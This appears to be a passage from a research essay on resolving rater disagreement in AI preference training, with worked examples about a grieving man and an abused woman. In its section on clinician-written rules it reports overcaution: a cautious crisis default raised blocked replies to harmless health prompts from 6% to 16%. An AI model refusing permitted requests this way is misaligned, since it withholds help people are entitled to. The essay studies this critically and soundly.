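Personalisation gives each user their own scores for replies. Nobody can collect thousands of judgments from every user, so most methods assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few common components. The developer learns the components from many people's choices, then estimates a new user's mixture from a few of that user's choices.

Suppose a developer believes that 60% of users think like the six raters and 40% like the four. On milder prompts about distress, the first group picks the gentler of two replies 20% of the time and the second group 70%. If a user picks the gentler reply twice, the chance that they belong to the second group rises from 40% to

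(0.4 × 0.7²) / (0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.2²) = 89%

A personalised model would then give this user reply B. But the two choices may have been about a bad day at work, before his wife died. They are evidence of the tone he likes, and only weak evidence of whether he is suicidal.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn the common components from datasets that don't record which rater made which choice. Their method worked for new users, including some unlike those in the data, but they tested it on physical control tasks, where preferences are simpler than in conversations about grief.

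For text, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that met the user's known wishes and one that did not, and people checked that both were of good general quality. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right reply 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Models fine-tuned for personalisation scored 49% to 68%.

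The general-purpose models, including Gemini-3-Flash, didn't see the user's history in the main test, so their results are weak evidence for the failure of personalisation that the paper reports. They could do better than chance only because many personal wishes overlap with what most people want, or because the rejected replies were slightly worse in general. (Human checkers rated the rejected replies 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0.) Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote both replies. The personalised models' low scores are more informative, although the test has only one question per user and some of those methods were designed to learn from several. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't rely on an inferred preference to decide whether a model asks someone about suicide.

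The main objection to personalisation is that it gives distressed people what they like, and better inference wouldn't answer that. Users can prefer flattering advice that does them no good, and a man who wants to avoid help may reward a model for not offering any. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a similar concern that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and notes calls to limit it.

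Fixed limits on personalisation can answer much of this objection. The developer excludes replies that fail a requirement, then picks the remaining reply the user would like best. If every reply to a possibly suicidal message must ask about the person's safety, only A and C remain. A user who thinks like the six raters gets A and one who thinks like the four gets C, so the model asks both about their safety, but in different ways.

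The wording of the limit determines how much choice is left. If the reply must also include a crisis line, A is the only candidate that passes, and everyone gets it until someone writes a version of C with a phone number. The limit also goes against the preference of the four raters for a reply that doesn't ask. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that users can steer within an acceptable range, but someone still has to set that range, and users' preferences alone can't determine it.

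### Model judges can undo the choice

A developer may decide that a model should refuse a request if any group of raters considers it unsafe to answer. Developers often use another language model to judge a model's replies, and Zhang and colleagues found that such judges penalise this kind of policy.

On potentially harmful prompts where human raters had disagreed, the judge chose a reply that complied over one that refused 68% of the time. It chose the refusal 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help won 22% of their comparisons and lost 71%. On ambiguous prompts, the judge scored replies that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for replies that asked what the user meant.

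Zhang and colleagues then used their distributional reward model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. In 21 of the top 50, some replies complied and others didn't, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six other cases a model asked for clarification, and it lost five. These are small samples, and newer judges may behave differently. But selecting models by such a benchmark would push a developer towards compliance and away from clarifying questions, whatever policy the training was meant to teach.

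The effect on the reply the widower receives is hard to predict. Reply C partly asks for clarification, which could count against it, while Reply A urges him to seek help, which these judges tend to reward. Either way, the judge's tendencies could replace the developer's decision about how to handle the raters' disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Removing them would stop the benchmark from penalising a reasonable policy, but also leave the model untested on the prompts where its behaviour is most disputed. A developer could move those prompts to a separate test that checks whether the model follows the chosen policy.

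### When no compromise exists

The widower example makes the problem look easier than it is, because most of these rules select C. Acceptable compromises seem fairly common. Chua and colleagues found that all but one of 107 prompts had a reply that a majority accepted. But when two out of three raters accept a reply, the third may still find it unacceptable, and some requests leave little room for a compromise between yes and no.

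Suppose a woman whose partner has been violent asks how to read his messages secretly, to find out whether he plans to hurt her. Six raters want the model to refuse, because she could be breaking the law and he might attack her if he found out. Four want it to help, because the information could protect her. A third reply that offers a few vague hints would satisfy neither group, because it gives some help but less than the four want.

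| | Refuse | Comply | Vague hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six raters | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Four raters | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Lowest group score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Choosing the reply with the highest mean score leads to refusal. Protecting the worst-off group and penalising spread both lead to the vague hints, which everyone considers a bad reply. These two rules reward agreement, even when people agree that a reply is poor. A developer can guard against this by requiring a minimum score, but in this case no reply would meet it.

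The max-min rule does better in theory if it can choose between replies at random. A model that refused half the time and complied half the time would give each group an average score of 3. In practice, two women in the same danger could get opposite answers by chance, and either could get the other answer by asking again.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest a different kind of fairness, in which a group that loses one decision gains influence over others. If 40% of the people consulted would help the woman, they should prevail in about 40% of comparable decisions over time. This makes sense when the same people live with all the decisions, as members of a club do. Here the raters share influence across many decisions, but each woman receives only one answer and doesn't benefit if the other side prevails next time.

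A better approach is to write a new reply. The woman wants to know whether she is in danger, and reading her partner's phone is only one way to find out. A reply could decline to explain how to get into the phone, but tell her how to save the threats he has already sent, which signs suggest that violence is about to get worse, and how to reach a domestic violence adviser without him noticing. If both groups gave that reply a 4, the conflict would have come from the candidates the language model happened to produce. If the four still gave it a 1 because she needs to see the messages tonight, the raters disagree about what the model should do, and no method of combining their scores will produce a reply they can all accept.

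## Down-weighting or discarding contested judgments

When raters disagree, a developer may decide to learn less from their judgments, or nothing at all. Down-weighting can mean giving less influence to comparisons that divide raters, to raters who seem unreliable, or to votes that express only a slight or uncertain preference. These practices can have opposite effects on the same vote. Suppose six of ten raters slightly prefer reply A and four strongly prefer reply B. Down-weighting divided comparisons largely discards all ten votes, down-weighting raters who seem unreliable might discard the four votes for B, and down-weighting slight preferences gives those four votes extra influence.

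### Weighting comparisons by agreement

The simplest rule is a filter that keeps a comparison only if raters agree closely enough. A graded version multiplies each comparison's training loss by a weight that rises with agreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, start from

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of votes for one reply, after leaving out ties and giving reliable raters more say. The result is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. They then soften it:

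weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The table sets λ to 1 and treats all raters as equally reliable.

| Raters' split | s | Softened weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 8–2 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 6–4 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 5–5 | 0 | 0.50 |

If s alone were the weight, a 6–4 comparison would count 3% as much as a unanimous one, but after softening it counts 58% as much.

A low weight doesn't teach the model that a comparison is contested, because the target, unlike a soft label, is still a plain win for A. Halving the loss doesn't change which scores would minimise it, so the weight matters only when the comparison conflicts with others.

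Suppose the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. Four of the six pairs in the worked case disappear, including every pair that contains A, leaving only the judgments that B and C beat D. A model trained on these pairs learns to avoid the bland condolence but learns nothing about whether to ask outright about suicide. Its score for A depends on how it generalises from other prompts. A may score badly if raters of those prompts mostly rewarded warmth, and well if they mostly rewarded referrals to professional help.

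Training on the votes can turn a 60–40 split between two responses into a model that gives the response the majority preferred 98% of the time. Discarding the comparison avoids this by leaving the model closer to its earlier behavior. But that behavior may be bad, and the developer loses a chance to correct it.

### What published datasets leave out

NVIDIA documents the filters for its HelpSteer datasets unusually clearly. About 1,000 people scored replies for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Three raters judged each reply, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, then dropped a pair of replies if those scores still differed by more than two points on either one, which removed about 10% of the samples. The contractor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others,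 and the filters together excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preferences rather than misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues had to restore the missing pairs to study disagreement.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar rule to direct comparisons. They dropped 10% of tasks because the raters' three closest answers were too far apart, and left out the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreements raises agreement regardless of what caused them.

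*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has over 40,000 comparisons, still used the rule. The paper describes the excluded samples as either too subjective or cases where raters missed something important. The researchers also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and replies, which probably removed some emotionally charged prompts before raters could disagree about them.

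Keeping the three closest scores can leave a polarising reply in the dataset while hiding the disagreement about it. Suppose HelpSteer2's procedure drew its raters from the ten in the worked case. The first three would include people from both groups 80% of the time. Their scores for A would then differ by three points, so two more raters would join. Any five of the ten include at least three from the same group, who give identical scores, and the procedure would keep those three. The dataset would record A as an undisputed 5 about 74% of the time and an undisputed 2 the other 26%.

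### The Dawid–Skene method

Weighting raters requires an estimate of how reliable each one is, usually without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and Huang and colleagues apply it to preference pairs, where the possible answers are A, B and a tie. It works as follows:

1. Guess the true answer to each comparison, for instance from the vote shares.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when the true answer is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. Uncertain guesses count fractionally.
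3. Update the guesses. For each possible true answer, multiply how common it is overall by the probability that each rater would have answered as they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

A rater's reliability is their chance of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer and that raters err independently. Huang and colleagues write that they don't intend to force a single objectively correct answer on people, but the calculation treats every departure from the inferred answer as a mistake.

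### When the score punishes a minority

Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of responses. They all share a view on 60 pairs, but on the other 40, which are emotionally charged, the same six raters always disagree with the same four. All ten are equally careful, each recording their own view correctly 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the method gives each rater one accuracy figure and starts by treating both answers as equally likely.

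Once the method has taken the majority's view as the truth, it rates the six raters in the majority as 90% accurate. The four in the minority match that view on 90% of the shared pairs but only 10% of the charged ones, so it rates them as 58% accurate. The method weights each vote by the logarithm of the ratio of the rater's accuracy to their error rate, which is 2.20 for each of the six and 0.32 for each of the four. A minority vote therefore counts about 15% as much as a majority vote. After a 6–4 vote, the method puts the odds in favour of the majority's answer at about 146,000 to 1.

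If the developer then removes every rater who scored below 60%, all four are cut and the remaining panel looks excellent. If six of the ten had come from the other group, the scores would have been reversed.

Charged prompts are usually much rarer. If they made up one pair in 100, the four dissenting raters would score 89% and keep nearly all their influence. The odds after a 6–4 vote would still be 114 to 1, because the method treats the four raters' shared view as four independent errors.

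A rater's score also carries over from one subject to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a related model that multiplies the difference between two replies' scores by a number for each rater. A higher number means the rater's choices follow the scores more closely. The paper notes that this number stays the same in every context, so a number estimated from a rater's choices about recipes could be applied to their choices about grief.

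In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. As more items divided the groups, Dawid–Skene and similar methods recovered the minority's view less often, which is inevitable when a method returns one answer per item. The paper's own method infers a separate true answer for each group. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the simulated values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes a single true answer per item.

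The simulation favours their model because both assume that everyone in a group agrees when answering sincerely. Real demographic groups are much less uniform, as Ali and colleagues found with toxicity ratings. A developer would also have to identify the groups first, as with the max-min rule.

Filtering raters on subjective tasks can also remove honest disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spammers often answer less randomly than honest raters, which would happen if a spammer kept clicking the same option. Some filters removed honest raters who disagreed much more often than other filters that identified spammers about equally well. With most methods, removing more raters reduced the variety of opinion without identifying spammers more accurately.

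*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which models each rater separately, warns that weighting raters to match the majority could marginalise some perspectives more than majority voting does. Among the ten raters, for example, such weighting could count each of the four in the minority as less than one person, which a majority vote does not do.

### Filtering by consistency

A developer can avoid this problem by showing raters a comparison again and checking whether they repeat their answers. All four dissenters could pass such a test. Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effects of filtering raters by consistency, but in this analysis they did not measure consistency with a repeat test.

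An analysis of PluriHarms grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm. For each rater and theme, it divided the variance of the rater's scores within that theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. Raters with higher ratios counted as less consistent. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half, so removing them would raise the panel's average harm rating.

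Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix compares simulated panels of five with panels drawn from all raters. Labels flipped on 17 prompts when the panels of five came only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. The simulated filter also removed half of the raters, far more than a few outliers.

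A rater can have a high ratio without making errors, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a question about self-harm statistics and 90 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but has a higher variance than one who gives 90 to every mention of self-harm and so looks perfectly consistent. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. A filter based on the ratio could favour raters who react to the subject over those who read the request.

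Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model, and no one seems to have tested this yet. They advise developers to review flagged raters and items before excluding any.

### Weighting votes by strength or confidence

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a simple way to use the strength of a preference:

loss = −m × log P(preferred reply beats the other)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference has the same effect as three slight ones. On RewardBench, this raised a reward model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%.

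If each vote in the worked case counts for m points, where m is the gap between that rater's two scores, the results match those of the mean scores: A and B tie with 12 points each, and C beats A. This rule preserves the influence of a minority with strong feelings, whereas weighting votes by a reliability score may remove it.

Like the mean, it depends on raters using the scale in the same way. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters hired through one company mostly gave firm preferences, while those hired through another mostly rated the responses as nearly tied. The researchers suggest that the companies trained their raters differently, though the prompts also differed. Kaufmann and colleagues account for such differences by comparing the strength of preferences only within groups of similar judgments, such as those from a single rater.

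A rater's confidence is different from the strength of their preference, since they can be sure that one response is only slightly better. Confidence may also be a poor guide to how much weight a judgment deserves on emotionally charged prompts. A clinician who knows how hard it is to recognise suicidal intent could be less confident than a lay rater who has never had to do it.

### How much noise costs, and what weighting recovers

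The main argument for down-weighting is that wrong labels harm the trained model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. A reward model then compared its replies with those of a model trained on the original labels, where a win rate of 50% would mean the two did equally well.

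| Comparisons reversed | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

One method gives each vote a weight between 0 and 1. A vote with a weight of 1 counts as cast, a vote at 0.5 has no effect, and a vote at 0 counts as a vote for the other reply. The weight falls only when the model being trained clearly favors the other reply.

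The weighted models did well, but perhaps not because the method found the errors. At most half of the votes it flagged had been reversed. A rival method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate, although the votes it corrected were no more likely than others to have been reversed. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had reversed no votes, so some of the benefit probably comes from reducing the influence of every vote to which the model assigns a low probability.

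Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that matters for contested prompts. Suppose a developer knows the true gap between two replies' scores and wants to tell from a single vote whether someone reversed it. If reversed and genuine votes are equally common, even the best possible test is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|score gap|))

The error is 5% for a 95–5 split, because a vote against such a large majority is probably a slip, but 40% for a 60–40 split, which is little better than tossing a coin. Weighting individual votes therefore works best where raters nearly agree. The four votes for B also differ from the experiment's random reversals, because the raters who cast them shared a reason for choosing B.

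Huang and colleagues tested agreement weights and Dawid–Skene labels on real rater disagreement in the MultiPref dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data and measured how often its replies beat those of older GPT-4 models on two general benchmarks.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
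| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Agreement weights did little by themselves. The Dawid–Skene labels helped more, but they raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. The researchers drop ties before training, so part of the gain may come from discarding more comparisons.

The combined method also improved most results on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of scores as one rater, which gave them six artificial raters in place of about 1,000 real ones. They argue that scores still differ systematically between positions. Even so, the improvement is poor evidence that the method works by finding reliable people.

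None of these experiments measures how the models reply to people in distress. A filter could make those replies worse while raising a general benchmark score, because removing a few difficult prompts from training has little effect on the score of a test that includes few like them.

### Why contested prompts are costly to lose

Discarding a disputed comparison about a recipe does little harm when thousands of similar ones remain, but messages like the widower's are rare to begin with. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons concern people in distress, and a filter removes 20% of the ordinary comparisons and 60% of those 100. The distressed messages fall from 1% of the data to 0.5%. The 40 that remain are the ones where the right reply was most obvious, so the model gets the least guidance on the choices raters found hardest.

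The objection is weaker if the disputed votes are mostly careless, because careless votes offer no guidance. A developer can test for this by repeating some comparisons and including a few with an obvious answer, then removing raters who fail these checks, whichever reply they tend to favour. If the 6–4 split remains, an agreement filter is still useful for finding such comparisons, provided someone reads them before deciding whether to leave them out.

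## Escalation: rules, experts, deliberation and the public

Escalation means that someone other than the raters decides what the model should learn from a contested comparison. It is most useful when more votes wouldn't help, for instance because the raters disagree about how to weigh a mourner's feelings against a suicidal man's safety.

Developers also use "escalation" to mean passing a live conversation to another model or to a person. That decision must be made within seconds and affects one person, who may be in danger, whereas a contested training item can wait for weeks and the decision about it affects everyone who later sends a similar message.

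### From a split vote to new training data

To escalate a training item, a developer needs a criterion for selecting it, someone to decide it, and a way to put the decision back into the data.

The simplest rule is to escalate every pair on which raters disagree, but this would flag too many. In MultiPref, raters disagreed on 39% of about 10,000 pairs. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each of these would need about 650 hours, and many of the disagreements are about length or format. A developer could escalate only the disputed pairs whose prompts mention death, self-harm or violence.

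A better trigger would also show what kind of help an item needs. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked each rater for the range of scores they would accept instead of a single score. Wide ranges mean individual raters are unsure, so the item gets more context. Narrow ranges at different points on the scale mean raters disagree, so the item goes to a discussion. A rater who would accept any score from 20 to 100 for reply A probably can't tell what the widower means, while one who insists on 80 to 100 has a firm view.

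Their measure of disagreement could still miss the widower's case. It compares the overlap between raters' ranges with the overlap expected if the ranges were placed at random. If six raters put A between 80 and 100 and four put it between 20 and 40, 47% of rater pairs give the same range, well above the 20% overlap expected by chance. Two firm camps would therefore score as fairly good agreement.

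Disagreement between language models can also trigger escalation. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to choose which cases experts review when they revise a labelling guide. Models are less useful for settling the cases they find. The researchers had models debate 336 utterances on which two experts had initially disagreed. The debates reached the experts' eventual verdict only about half the time, even though the models could see each expert's original label. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a scoring guide without human labels made model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. It recommends using model disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

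The decision can cover one item or set a rule for similar ones. Suppose the decision-maker says that a model should ask about safety whenever a message could express suicidal thoughts, but should give a crisis line only once the person confirms the risk. Reply C is then the only candidate that complies, although six of the ten raters preferred A to C.

The developer can relabel the existing pairs, ask raters to judge them again under the new rule, have an expert write an ideal reply, or reward the model directly for following the rule. In every case, the developer should not change the overruled raters' reliability scores, because those raters voted before the rule existed.

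### Three roles for raters

Who should settle a disagreement depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which researchers often mix without saying so. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what people in a community think. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

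| Raters' role | Who should settle a contested case | How to combine the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | The author of the rule | One answer, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | Whoever knows more | Usually one answer, since a majority may be more reliable than an individual |
| Evidence about people's views | A representative sample of those people | Keep the vote shares, because the split is the finding |
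| Authority | A randomly chosen public panel | Whatever procedure is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

InstructGPT used the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, an informal kind of escalation. Anthropic's early work was closer to the second, since it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But Anthropic also ran a channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne points out diluted the independent judgment the company was paying for.

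Coyne thinks mixing authority with extension is worse, because a panel can't bind a developer that removes its members for disagreeing. A company that advertises the verdict of experts or the public but keeps control may also appear to have shifted responsibility for harm when it is still responsible.

### Assigning roles one question at a time

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each. Matters of style can go to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product talks. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and political controversies for a representative public. The widower's case also divides into several questions:

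| Question | Role | Who could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people who send this message are in danger, and does asking help them? | Evidence about facts | Clinicians and researchers |
| Do other mourners find the question hurtful? | Evidence about people's views | Bereaved people |
| Should the wording be plain or gentle? | Extension | The developer |
| How many mourners may a reply upset in order to help one person in danger? | Authority | A public panel |

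Ten raters choosing between A and B have to guess the facts and weigh the values in a single vote. The disagreement is easier to handle if researchers estimate the facts first and a panel then weighs the values. If researchers estimated that 2% of the senders were in danger, the panel could decide whether asking a question that might help one person justifies upsetting up to 49 others who don't need it. If the estimate were 20%, the ratio would be only four to one, and the panel might find the decision easy.

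The method depends on people judging the qualities separately, which they can't always do. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored the likelihood of harm and its severity almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91. For empathy and boundaries, the correlation was 0.90 for one psychiatrist, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third. A developer who sent the empathy and boundary scores to different training processes would separate two distinct judgments by the third psychiatrist, but would treat what is mostly one judgment by the first as two.

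The developer must also decide who answers each question, and that choice can determine the outcome. For example, the developer might send the question of whether a reply should include a crisis line to clinicians, treating it as a factual question about what prevents suicide, or to the public, treating it as a question about how much intrusion people should tolerate.

Finally, the separate answers have to be combined into one reply. Coyne acknowledges this problem and responds that any training on a single score already weighs the qualities against each other, usually without anyone choosing the weights. Designers, experts or the public could choose them. Bachmann and colleagues favor deciding such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is reasonable, though somebody still has to convene the council and choose the experts.

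### Replacing raters' preferences with written rules

OpenAI had a practical reason to rely less on raters' own judgment. In one of its experiments, when messages were about self-harm, some raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is little help to people elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of what happens when instructions leave raters to rely on personal biases.

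Their method divides a written policy into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training uses

total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability)

with one weight for each statement. The researchers fitted the weights so that replies following the policy scored higher than replies breaking it. They needed only 518 hand-labelled replies to tune the instructions for the grading model.

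In the widower example, the pooled votes gave C a score of 2.03, A and B 1.80 each, and D 0. If the developer adds 1 point for asking about safety, C rises to 3.03 and A to 2.80, while B stays at 1.80. The top two responses then both ask about safety, and C still ranks above A because of the raters' votes. If the developer instead adds the point for including a crisis line, A wins with 2.80 to C's 2.03.

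Mu and colleagues compared their method with training for helpfulness alone and with training that also used raters' safety judgments. Team members who knew the policy checked the replies.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With raters' safety judgments | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

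The rules struck a better balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals, although the model trained on raters' judgments was safer. The comparison partly reflects how OpenAI collected its data. The first model trained on the safety judgments refused every safe request in the test because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers added more such examples before making the comparison, but the raters' data may still have been worse than it needed to be.

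These figures are also of little use for judging how the model responds to distress, because the human check covered 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a flat refusal, but none that called for the more empathetic refusal the policy reserved for people considering self-harm. The model initially handled empathetic refusals poorly and improved when the researchers included more prompts that called for them in training.

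More fundamentally, Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy. Rule-based rewards can make a model follow a decision about the widower, but people have to make that decision first.

### OpenAI's guides and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI described such a process in October 2025. It mapped the possible harms, measured how often they occurred, had outside clinicians review its definitions and policies, retrained the model and measured again. Its written guides describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and doesn't want. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies and rated the models' answers.

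The table gives the results for its hardest test conversations. The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5.

| Subject | Fewer undesired replies, according to clinicians | Compliance with OpenAI's guides in automated tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | From 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | From 77% to 91% |
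| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | From 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show that the model learned to follow the guides, which is good evidence that written rules can change behaviour, but they can't show that the rules are right. The clinicians' ratings, a more independent test, also improved. However, OpenAI reports only relative reductions, so a 52% drop could mean a fall from 40% to about 19% of replies or from 10% to about 5%.

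OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The widower's message could well be such a sign. The update therefore counts against reply B, but it doesn't settle whether a reply should give him a crisis line immediately.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for the Claude models. Under the January 2026 version, a user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles if there are no signs of risk. A man who only wanted company could use this option unless Claude took his first message as a sign of risk, and the six raters and the four would probably also disagree about whether it was one.

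### Rules written by clinicians

Developers can let clinicians write the rules instead of only reviewing them. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried this with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology on the research team. The team drafted four rules from published guidelines, and the trainees corrected and finalised them. One rule requires the reply to include a recognised crisis resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. A language model answers factual questions about the message and the reply, and a program applies the rules to its answers, so anyone can trace a verdict to a particular rule and fact.

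The trainees labelled 94 messages independently and fully agreed on 41. They resolved one disagreement at a meeting and used a protocol agreed in advance to decide whose label would stand in the other 52. Lyu and colleagues kept the overruled labels and repeated their analysis with them. No conclusion changed direction, and no result moved by more than 9.8 percentage points. Repeating the analysis this way takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on which expert's label was chosen.

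The most consequential choice was what to do when the model couldn't tell whether someone was in crisis. The engineers had set the system to assume a crisis, initially as a default and not on clinical advice. If the model were unsure about the widower, the system would treat him as suicidal. It would accept only A and reject B, C and D for not mentioning a crisis line, even though all ten raters thought C was good.

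Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of this caution on 500 health-related prompts that most safety filters classified as harmless. After they revised the rules and the questions put to the model, the number of replies the system blocked rose from 30 (6%) to 80 (16%). The clinicians' rule changes accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks and the reworded questions for the rest. The cautious default contributed to the increase, but both trainees chose to keep it when the researchers showed them the results. Even when clinicians write every rule, therefore, whoever implements the system can still determine much of its behaviour.

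Models can also misapply a clear rule. Lyu and colleagues gave the same rules to a language model acting as a judge. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, it marked 55 as needing one. When they asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it detected a resource in 54 of them. The judge did raise fewer false crisis alarms than the rule-based system, in 28% of cases compared with 48%.

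When Bentley and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in their detailed suicide-safety form, its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 among individual clinicians. But the models they tested as judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians placed in the most harmful category. A developer who uses a model to apply experts' rules should have experts check a sample of the replies it passes.

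### Asking the public

A public panel is best suited to decide questions about values, such as how many grieving people a reply may upset to help one suicidal person. The usual group of raters is too small and too unrepresentative to decide them.

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested a version of this in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, which Anthropic then trained on the result. In this approach, called Collective Constitutional AI, the public chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Coyne regards it as a mixture of authority and evidence, because the principles get their authority from the people who chose them, but the model interprets them using what it has learned from its training data.

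In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec, and then decided which changes to adopt. In Coyne's terms, the survey provided evidence about people's views without giving them authority, because their answers didn't bind the company. Such evidence is valuable, especially if a developer learns that it has misjudged public opinion. But a company that keeps the final say shouldn't present the resulting rule as the public's decision.

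Bereaved people may also find a binding vote hard to accept, because they are a small minority who might lose every vote about grief. Coyne notes that losing a majority vote is easier to accept when there are many votes and the losers can expect to win some. Bereaved people could give evidence to the panel before it decides, which would inform the majority but wouldn't guarantee them any influence.

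### Whether discussion settles disagreements

Raters could also talk to each other, which can work very well when a question has a right answer. *Cicero* (2018), a system in which raters argue over several turns, raised individual accuracy on a word-association task from 66.7% to 98.8%. A rater who has noticed the right answer can explain it to the others, which voting doesn't allow.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements remain after discussion. They recruited 316 people to decide either whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. People who disagreed met in small online groups, explained their choices over two rounds and then answered again in private. They could also mark a case as irresolvable. The analysis covers 308 group discussions.

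Discussion improved accuracy on the sentences about people and places. Letting people reconsider without discussion made no detectable difference, even when they could see how others had voted. Hearing other people's reasons seems to have mattered more than the pressure of being outnumbered, though each comparison condition had only about 25 participants.

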